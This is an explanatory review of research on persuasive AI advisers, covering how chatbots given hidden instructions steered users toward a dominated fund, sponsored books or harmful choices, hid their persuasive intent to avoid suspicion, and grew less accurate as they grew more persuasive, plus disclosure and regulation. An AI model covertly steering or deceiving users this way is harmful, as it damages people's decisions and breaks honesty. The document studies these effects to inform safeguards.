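# Persuasive AI advisers: how they can manipulate users, and whether conflicting information or warnings help

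## What is a persuasive AI adviser, and when does its advice manipulate?

An AI adviser is a computer system that recommends an answer or a choice to a user, who then makes the decision. Most are now chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. People consult them about money, health, politics and work. A persuasive adviser is one whose arguments change what users believe or choose. Because an argument can convince without being correct, a fluent adviser can talk users into mistakes as well as out of them.

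Financial advice is a clear case because one product can be indisputably worse than another. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two invented funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees, so that for any given investor one fund paid out more whatever the market did. Of those who chose without advice, 63.7% picked the better fund, compared with 34.4% of those who first consulted a chatbot instructed to promote the worse one. Users didn't know about the instructions, which named the fund to promote but supplied no arguments for it. Such a system is a conflicted adviser, meaning that its owner or its instructions favour one option whether or not that option is best for the user.

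Worry about such systems predates the experiments, and took shape around the time of OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, on online forums about AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes imagined a person who knows that an AI avatar may lie and show fake sources, talks to it anyway, and has an even chance of coming away trusting it more than any other source. She gave a 15% chance that this would become feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, and 30% each for two milder versions, a companion with the influence of an opinionated partner and an assistant people trust on questions they cannot check. She called these "very made-up numbers" and guessed that the threat was perhaps ten times smaller than the standard alignment failures. She was concerned because persuasion is easy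 to train, since a developer can pay people to chat and then ask what they now think. But she also argued that evolution should have left people hard for strangers to manipulate, and that political canvassing seems to achieve very little. Others in these discussions expected persuasion to improve slowly, along with defences against it, but still feared a gradual decline in society's ability to notice and solve its problems.

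### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Unlike coercion, persuasion in the broad sense is influence on a belief or action that the person could in principle resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or misrepresents information, in ways likely to worsen the person's decisions. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Much manipulation involves no falsehood. An appeal to guilt, for example, can change what someone does without changing what they think is true.

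For most purposes, manipulation can be defined as influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting weaknesses in judgement, rather than by giving the user reasons they can weigh.

This distinction concerns how someone is persuaded, whatever the outcome. Rational persuasion can still cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who hears good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal and does so, unaware that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A concealed aim can also lead users to a good choice, as it did in the fund experiment, where the hidden instruction favored the better fund in roughly half of the advice conversations. Wrong advice and manipulative advice are therefore separate problems, although they often occur together, and counting wrong decisions in an experiment is not enough to show that anybody was manipulated.

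El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the categories are also hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Each of the two funds was cheaper on one of its two fees, so an adviser could praise the worse fund's low fee and never mention its other fee. Every statement would be true and relevant, but the user would get a false picture of the total cost, and the technique would depend on the user not adding up the fees. That looks like manipulation, but fact-checking each statement would not detect it.

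Older definitions of manipulation rely on intent. Susser and colleagues, whom El-Sayed and colleagues quote, describe it as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities, and Carroll and colleagues list intent beside incentives, covertness and harm. A court can look for a human salesman's intent in his commission, his emails and what he told his colleagues, but a chatbot leaves much less evidence. The fund experiment is about the easiest case, because the prompt contains the order to promote a particular fund, yet even there no person wrote or chose the arguments that users read. Barnes described a harder case in *Risks from AI persuasion*, in which a company trains a system on naive customer feedback. The training rewards answers that people like, and the system ends up confirming their existing misconceptions, although nobody set out to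 build a persuader. Asking the model why it gave the advice doesn't establish intent either, because its reply is also generated text and may not describe what produced the advice.

El-Sayed and colleagues therefore define manipulative output by its likely effect and its method, whether or not anyone intended to manipulate. This makes the definition broad. Because it covers "misrepresenting information", it may include a chatbot's convincing but accidental factual error, which many people would call a mistake, reserving the word "manipulation" for something worse.

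European law has moved some way in the same direction. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, summarises Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act in *Prohibited practices* as banning AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. Under the full wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

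The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator need not prove that anyone aimed to distort behaviour. Intent still matters, though, because "purposefully" qualifies "manipulative". The harm condition matters at least as much for ordinary advice. The ban surely doesn't cover advice that loses a participant a few pence on an invented fund. There would be a stronger case for applying it to advice that led someone to pay needless fees on real savings for thirty years, since small annual charges compound.

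### How experiments measure the effect of advice

Experiments on AI advice usually have three steps. In *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), participants predicted people's incomes and rated their confidence in each prediction, then saw the AI's recommendation, then gave a final prediction. Psychologists call this set-up a judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people tell good AI advice from bad, and 20 of them collected an answer both before and after the advice.

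Researchers need the user's answer from before the advice to tell whether the advice changed that particular user's choice. If a user and an adviser both choose option A, the user may have followed the advice or may have preferred A all along. In the fund experiment, Greubel and colleagues did not use a first answer. They compared people who had received advice with people who had not, which is a sound way to estimate the average effect but doesn't show which individuals changed their minds.

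Two measures dominate this literature, and both apply where an answer is plainly right or wrong. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations after which the user ends with a wrong decision. Under-reliance is the share of right recommendations after which the user ends with a wrong decision. Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong and 80 right:

| | Advice wrong (20 cases) | Advice right (80 cases) |
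|---|---|---|
| User ends right | 10 | 64 |
| User ends wrong | 10 | 16 |
| Measure | Over-reliance: 10/20 = 50% | Under-reliance: 16/80 = 20% |

Over-reliance has the higher rate here but causes 10 mistakes, while under-reliance causes 16, because over-reliance is a percentage of the adviser's wrong recommendations and under-reliance is a percentage of its right ones. This user makes 74 right decisions. Copying the adviser every time would have produced 80, with over-reliance at 100%. If both of the user's rates stay the same but the adviser gives 80 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones, the user makes 40 mistakes by following bad advice and 4 by ignoring good advice, or 44 in all, compared with 26 before. The harm from a given level of over-reliance therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong, and a conflicted adviser may be wrong very often.

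Over-reliance as defined also includes some errors that the adviser did not cause. Raees and Papangelis set out the possible sequences of first answer, advice and final answer. In the traditional scheme, a user who was wrong at first, received wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as over-reliant. Nine of their 22 studies therefore used a narrower measure, relative self-reliance, which covers only cases where the user was right at first and the adviser contradicted them. This measure is more informative for a study of persuasion. Suppose that, in the same 20 cases of wrong advice, the user's first answer was wrong in 4 and stayed wrong, and was right in the other 16, of which the user abandoned 6. Over-reliance is still 50%, but the user kept 10 of 16 right answers, or 62.5%, and the advice can have caused only 6 of the 10 errors.

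Neither figure shows whether a user was unreasonable to follow the advice, since someone who cannot check an answer may be wise to trust an adviser that is usually right. A stricter benchmark calculates how much the evidence should have changed the user's mind. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, often online crowd workers, and about half of the papers list this as a limitation.

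Confidence needs its own measure. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right: a well-calibrated person who reports being 70% sure, many times over, is right about 70% of those times. Someone who is right less often than that is overconfident, and someone who is right more often is underconfident. The same test applies to an adviser that attaches a confidence score to its recommendations. Ma and colleagues use a standard summary, the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

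ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right in group − average confidence in group|

If a user reports 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 35 right (70%), the gap is 0.2. If they report 60% confidence on another 50 and get 30 right (60%), there is no gap. Each group is half the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1. Because the gaps are absolute values, the error doesn't show whether people are too sure or too hesitant. Researchers have to check each group to find out.

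### Fair deliberation as a yardstick

Many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed correct answer, such as whether a country should tax fossil fuels more heavily or change its voting system. For these questions, researchers measure belief shift, which is the user's rating of a statement after the conversation minus the rating before it. Someone who moves from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale has shifted by 2. A control group matters because people seldom give exactly the same rating twice and chatting itself may have some effect.

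Belief shift measures how far a person's belief moved, but not whether the change was an improvement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging the shift against a process that most people would accept as fair, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a representative random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them argue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. If conversations with an AI system move opinion the way such deliberation did, that is some evidence that the influence is benign. If they move opinion differently, someone should investigate why. Political opponents can accept this standard without agreeing on the right answer, as long as they agree that the procedure is fair.

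To test the idea, Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A quarter of the participants served as controls and chatted about travel. The rest discussed policy proposals, drawn from 65 that four earlier deliberative polls had put to citizens. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for political questions and 1.30 for questions about AI policy, counting movement in either direction. Across proposals, the average shifts went in the same direction as in the deliberative polls more than chance would explain (p = 0.02 for the political questions, p = 0.01 for those on AI). The travel conversations produced no such pattern.

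Unlike deliberation, the chatbots did not bring people closer together. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but was essentially unchanged after the AI conversations. The spread of opinion grew slightly, although the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, where a fellow citizen from the other party would push back, but their data cannot confirm this.

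A deeper problem is that the standard is a process, fair discussion, but the benchmark compares outcomes. A chatbot could score well by manipulating people in the same direction that a fair discussion would have moved them. An unusually well-informed chatbot could lead people away from the polls' conclusions for excellent reasons and score badly. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge both problems and advise developers not to train models towards the benchmark. The polls also go out of date, and every participant was American.

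This experiment did not test whether the method can catch an adviser with a conflict of interest, because the researchers told the models only to be discussion partners and gave them no side to promote. The method would suit that purpose reasonably well, at least on public questions where a recent poll exists. Hewitt and colleagues think that divergences that materially benefit the company that makes the model are among those that would deserve special concern.

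## Can an AI adviser steer people into worse choices, and does disclosing its interest help?

The drop from 63.7% to 34.4% in the fund experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can talk people into a worse choice, because the design leaves no doubt about which fund was worse. Greubel and colleagues gave each investor 100 units of an experimental currency, worth 25 pence, in each of six periods. Investors first decided how many units, from 15 to 100, to put into an index fund, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. They saw the two fund providers' fees only after making this decision. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. In each period, the index behind both funds rose 30% with probability 0.7 or fell 10% with probability 0.3.

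If x is the amount invested per period, β the purchase fee and α the percentage fee, the investor ends with

final value = (x − β) × (1 − α) × G

where G is what one unit invested in every period grows to by the end. G depends only on the index, so it is the same for both providers, and only (x − β)(1 − α) matters. An investor who puts in all 100 units gets 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 from A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 from B, each multiplied by G. B wins however the market does. For someone who invests 45, A wins, with 39.13 against 37.83. The two providers break even at x ≈ 66.7, so A is better up to 66 and B from 67 upwards. Economists call the worse fund *dominated*: no taste for risk and no view about the market could justify choosing it.

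The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and its instructions included the amount invested and both providers' fees. Greubel and colleagues randomly assigned it a provider to promote. They instructed it to answer in at most three short sentences, to "subtly steer" undecided users towards that provider and never to mention this assignment. When the researchers replaced the order to promote a provider with a neutral request, the same model picked the better one in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so incompetence doesn't explain the bad advice.

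In a second version, the chatbot came from the investor's "bank", played by another participant who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted provider. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice. In a third, a human participant who could earn the same £2.50 gave the advice by chat. Each version had 600 investors, and 300 more chose without advice. A smaller trial with 200 investors used advisers who said they worked in financial advice.

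| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Chatbot from the bank, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Human, lay | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Human, professional | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

Compared with no advice, the chatbot without a disclosed interest raised the share of better choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot also swayed choices more than lay advisers with the same incentive, by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. The evidence that the chatbots swayed choices more than professional advisers is much weaker. With the two chatbot versions pooled,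 the difference was not statistically significant when the advice was bad and was significant only at the 10% level when it was good.

Bad advice misled even people who would have chosen well alone. Among investors who put in 67 units or more, for whom B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice. That fell to about 48% with a chatbot promoting the worse fund, and to 70.5% with lay human advisers. Greubel and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that financial literacy is enough protection. They are probably right, but the 87.7% overstates how well these investors understood the problem. Many may have just picked the fund with the lower management fee, which was always B. Investors who put in 66 or less, for whom A was better, chose correctly only 28.1% of the time, which is worse than chance. Literacy did help a little. Among people whose chatbot promoted the worse fund, each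 extra correct answer on a four-question quiz was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in correct choices.

### Hidden goals in shopping, money and personal advice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a much wider choice than one between two funds. In the study, 2,012 Americans who read e-books each picked a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, but most participants did not know this. One group used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books up the results. The others each talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which searched the catalogue for them.

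When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored one, not significantly more than the 22.4% who did so on the search page. When the researchers instructed it to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. The instruction to persuade therefore had a much larger effect than the conversational format alone. Results did not differ significantly among the five models.

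Because the sponsored books were a random selection, they were no worse on average than the others. The experiment therefore shows that an adviser can steer a reader's choice, but not that the reader ended up with a worse book.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants each played the role of someone in a written scenario, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work. They rated four choices, one best and three harmful, before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o. In the shopping scenarios, the harmful choices were a product that showed signs of being a scam, one that exceeded the budget, and one that was cheap at first but needed a costly subscription. In the emotional scenarios, they were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

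A neutral version of the chatbot tried to help. A manipulative version secretly tried to move the user to a particular harmful option. A third version had the same hidden goal and a list of manipulation strategies drawn from psychology. In the financial problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral chatbot, 61.4% with the manipulative one and 59.6% with the one that had the list. (The paper's abstract gives the first two figures as 35.8% and 62.3%, a smaller but still large difference.) In the emotional problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%.

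Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough and that tactics add little, but their design supports a narrower claim. Both manipulative chatbots worked under the same scoring rule, which gave 100 points for the target option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. Both also had the user's personality scores and were told to consider the weaknesses associated with those traits before choosing a strategy. The "simple" chatbot, which had no list of tactics, was therefore already well equipped to manipulate, and a model trained on so much human writing presumably doesn't need a list to come up with flattery or urgency. Each group also had only about 39 people, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The list may even have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial problems, 28.9% of people who met the chatbot with the list mentioned signs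 of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who met the one without it.

A better test gives the adviser a goal without encouraging it to manipulate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, tested their own company's Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, they gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the covert goal but told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. The comparison group turned over cards with arguments for the same side instead of talking to an AI. This made the test demanding, because the chatbot had to be more persuasive than one-sided text.

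On public policy, an automated check found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the model that wasn't. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on beliefs or actions, and both changed beliefs and willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did. In finance, where people divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, both versions again had more effect than the cards. The instruction to manipulate increased the effect on only one of four measures, strengthening a view the user already leaned towards. In health, the model without that instruction was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preference between two supplements, and only the model told to manipulate reversed more preferences than the cards did.

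So in money and politics, most of the effect comes from the AI's directional goal. The health result may be weak because the model has built-in caution about health, or because the cards written as reviews from other users were unusually convincing. Results in India differed from those in the two Western countries on most measures.

### What disclosure changed

Greubel and colleagues expected investors to follow a bank's chatbot less often when its interest was disclosed, whether it promoted the better or the worse fund. They found no statistically significant difference in either case. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosure raised the share of better choices by 0.8 percentage points. When it promoted the better fund, investors followed it slightly more often than they followed the chatbot with no stated interest.

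Salvi and colleagues went further than a general notice by warning one group that the chatbot would promote some products and labelling each promoted book "Sponsored". For another group, they instructed the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent. After the choice, they asked everyone whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. "Correctly identified" in the table is the average share of the books a person named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias was counted as zero.

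| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

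The warning and labels together lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version in February 2026, about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the comparison is between two separately recruited groups. This is a minor weakness, since they recruited both groups in the same way.

A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that, in both experiments, disclosure could have done anything from nothing to removing about a third of the adviser's effect. In the fund experiment, disclosure might have saved up to about 9 of the 29 points lost to bad advice. In the book experiment, the labels might have removed up to 12 or 13 of the 34 points that persuasion added over neutral listing. Both results rule out the possibility that users largely ignore the advice once they know about a conflict of interest.

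Hiding the intent reduced persuasion much more than revealing it did, because the models toned down their sales talk to stay unnoticed. They still beat neutral listing by 13.8 points, and only 14.6% of users reported any bias. Even when the models persuaded openly and without a label, only 22.3% of users reported bias, though those who did could usually name the right books. A company that cares about its reputation might well accept the smaller effect to attract so little suspicion.

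Before the debriefing, each person could keep the book or swap it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers then revealed the scheme and offered the swap again. The 5-point fall in the last column of the table means that roughly one in seven of the people who had kept a book they were persuaded to choose now gave it up. Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, but it could equally reflect indifference, since most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. Nobody could swap for a different book, so the figures can't show how many people would have gone back to their own first preference.

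Other evidence on disclosure is more encouraging. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), with about 500 people in each of three groups, reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive in conversations about policy. This may be partly because telling users that the chatbot is trying to change their minds gives them a reason to question every argument it makes, whereas a bank's bonus is only a possible motive. That can't be the whole explanation, because the warning in the book experiment was nearly as direct. It may also matter that people often already have opinions about policy to fall back on, while few have opinions about five novels they haven't read. A later section covers warnings about a chatbot's manner rather than its interests, but one result is less encouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*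 (2026), people who discussed a personal dispute with a flattering chatbot saw it differently after a warning, but it influenced them just as much.

### Why telling users may not protect them

To correct for biased advice, a user needs to know which way it leans and what the answer would be without it. The investors in the fund experiment learned that the bank had an interest, but not how large the bonus was or which choice triggered it. They could guess that the bank gained from whatever its chatbot recommended, but not which fund was cheaper. In this design, someone who did the opposite of the recommendation would have been wrong about half the time. Someone who ignored it would have had to compare the fees without help, and investors with 66 units or less did that correctly only 28.1% of the time. When the chatbot with no disclosed interest promoted the better fund, 74.4% of that group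 chose correctly, so distrusting all advice would have meant losing a lot of useful help.

A label can also be attached to the wrong text. In the book experiment, the techniques most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the other books and flat, perfunctory descriptions of them, and nothing marked those passages as advertising. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside one title may discount the praise for it but still accept the lukewarm descriptions of the other books. The models' sales techniques barely changed when the labels were present, except that the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a mark of quality.

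Many users also fail to connect the notice with the advice. Even with labels on screen throughout, the average score for identifying promoted books was 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the product and did not apply it to the chatbot's reasoning. Consistent with this, people who had seen the labels gave up their books after the debriefing as often as people who had not, as if the explanation were new to them too.

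Some people miss the notice. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 79.1% of those who saw the disclosure of intent remembered it at the end, compared with 97.8% for a plain label identifying the chatbot as AI. Recall can overstate how many people noticed a label, since 29.5% of the group with no label also reported seeing one. The plain label added almost no information, because 98% of people without it already knew they were talking to a chatbot.

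Users might do better if they ask the chatbot for a neutral comparison table before it makes a recommendation. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Just Ask for a Table*, following up work by Wu and colleagues in which chatbots recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price of the alternative. When the user's message asked for a table first, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 53.0% to zero across two from OpenAI. For the fund investors, a table of total costs would have settled the question. But the tests involved no human users, and the models had only a mild hint about sponsorship. A chatbot under strict orders to stick to one provider could produce a slanted table. Maier and colleagues also report that two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and they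 don't expect asking for a table to limit that kind of harm.

### How far the results carry over to real advice

The money at stake was tiny. By the payoff formula, an investor who put everything into the fund and chose the worse provider lost about 22 units on average, which is less than 6 pence. The largest average loss the design allowed was about 9 pence, so working through the fees was hardly worth the time, and accepting a confident recommendation was a reasonable shortcut. Akbulut and colleagues let people commit bonuses of a few dollars at most, and Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical choices. With a pension at stake, people would surely check more, but they would also face products that are harder to assess. Although small in pence, the fund loss was about 2% of the final value, the sort of difference that ordinary savers overlook.

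The experiments deliberately made it hard to check the adviser's claims. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online, and Akbulut and colleagues kept participants in the browser window. Real customers can open a price-comparison site or ask a friend, so the experiments probably overstate how much one adviser can influence someone who checks elsewhere. They don't show how many people would check.

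The conversations were also brief. Most investors sent the chatbot only a few messages, and the most common number was one. A person who uses the same assistant every day for a year may come to trust it far more, or may notice that it is steering them. None of the four experiments followed anyone beyond a single session, so they don't show which is more likely.

In every case, researchers had told the persuasive model which way to push. The results therefore show what a company could do with a chatbot, but they give little evidence of how often chatbots steer people unprompted. The instruction may not need to be blunt, since a soft mention of sponsorship in the operator's instructions was enough in the flight tests. Well-meant instructions don't guarantee good choices. After talking to Sabour and colleagues' neutral chatbot, people still switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter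 of the financial cases. The study had no group that rated the options twice without a chatbot, so some of those switches may have been ordinary changes of mind.

### What follows for regulation

Greubel and colleagues argue that the law should examine the goals companies build into advisers and the recommendations those advisers make, rather than rely on disclosure and customers' suspicion. The EU AI Act does little about this on its own. Article 50 generally requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but not whose interests it serves. The Act's ban on manipulative systems applies only under the demanding conditions set out earlier, and its list of high-risk uses does not mention personalised investment advice.

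Financial law offers stronger protection. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm whose chatbot uses a customer's circumstances to recommend a particular fund is generally giving investment advice. It must act in the client's best interests, manage conflicts and consider whether an equivalent product would do. Automation doesn't reduce those duties. However, recommending only a *provider*, a case close to the one in the experiment, may not count as investment advice. MiFID II also forbids firms to pay staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that programming a chatbot to favour a product falls under a comparable rule. That seems a natural extension, since an instruction in a prompt influences recommendations as a sales commission does and leaves a clearer record.

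In the United States, investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and brokers must follow Regulation Best Interest, which they cannot satisfy through disclosure alone. The Securities and Exchange Commission has stated that recommending a more expensive product is not in a retail customer's best interest if everything else is equal, which is almost exactly the case in the fund experiment.

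Their most specific proposal is a dominance screen. If two available products give the customer the same benefits, and one never pays more and sometimes pays less, the firm should not recommend the worse one unless it documents something about the customer that reverses the ranking. Firms would also keep records of each recommendation and the alternatives they considered. An auditor could apply this test without deciding whether the chatbot's language was manipulative, which makes it far easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. The auditor would need the customer's details, however, because in the experiment the better provider depended on the amount invested. The test would also catch only clear cases, since a firm could escape it by adding a small feature to the expensive fund. It would not cover advice about which novel to read or how to handle a quarrel with a friend.

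Greubel and colleagues suggest using customer satisfaction as another warning sign. Investors rated the chatbot with no disclosed interest 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A difference that size across thousands of customers might justify an audit. Still, people steered into the worse fund were, on average, fairly satisfied with the advice.

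## What makes an AI adviser persuasive, even when it is wrong?

In the fund experiment, the chatbot came up with its own arguments for the worse fund, and they worked. The best-supported explanation is that a chatbot can produce many relevant factual claims in seconds, and people tend to find a long series of claims convincing whether or not the claims are true. Confident wording, persistence when challenged, psychological tactics and tailoring to the individual may also contribute, but the evidence for each is more limited or more contradictory.

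### The number of factual claims

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

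The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic one told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to use a technique from research on persuasion, such as storytelling or moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values). The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic instruction. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction.

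Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 of these claims per conversation when given the fact-heavy instruction, and fewer than 10 when given any of the others. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

That figure isn't the effect of adding one more fact, because the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to give evidence may also make replies longer or better organised. The correlation of 0.77 between claims and persuasion rests on only eight instructions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, which is a lot for a single count but leaves more than half to other factors.

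Post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, mattered more than size. The researchers estimated that a model built with ten times the computing power would gain about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training. The researchers also did their own post-training, building a second model to predict how much each of at least a dozen candidate replies would change the user's mind, then sending the user the reply with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that open models achieved without it, and made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points. The researchers put the largest gain in persuasiveness from any kind of post-training at 51%.

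The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Fact-checking, mostly by an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, found 81% of all claims accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate dropped from 78% to 62%, and GPT-4.5 showed similar drops in two experiments. When they combined the most persuasive choices of model, instruction and training, the estimated persuasive effect reached 15.9 points, with 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive combination therefore produced nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition.

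David Rand, who co-wrote the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a bot that needs a huge number of facts runs out of good ones and starts using worse ones. On this account, the falsehoods are a by-product. To test whether they also help persuade, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary fact-heavy instruction. This is limited evidence, because the order raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to have much visible effect on opinions. More usefully, after controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that more false claims increased persuasion.

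### Debate champions and a slowed-down chatbot

If volume makes an adviser persuasive, a chatbot should out-persuade even skilled people, because it can write faster than anyone can type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten UK policy questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. Both effect columns below are in points on the 100-point scale.

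| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with a non-political chat | Lead of the AI over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three returned for a second attempt after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

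Hackenburg and colleagues closed the gap by holding the AI to the debaters' length and pace. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

This is better evidence than the correlations because participants were randomly assigned to the slowed version. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, since the limit changed the length, pace and content of the replies together. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, but they also enjoyed the conversation less. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slowed AI with far fewer claims. Coaching reportedly added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase,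 which implies a total of four or five. If only the number of claims mattered, the slowed AI should have been clearly more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters picked better points, or did something else well that a count of claims misses.

Even so, the count predicted the average effect well, accounting for 89% of the variation across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%. Participants could also barely spot false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was nearly unrelated to whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one).

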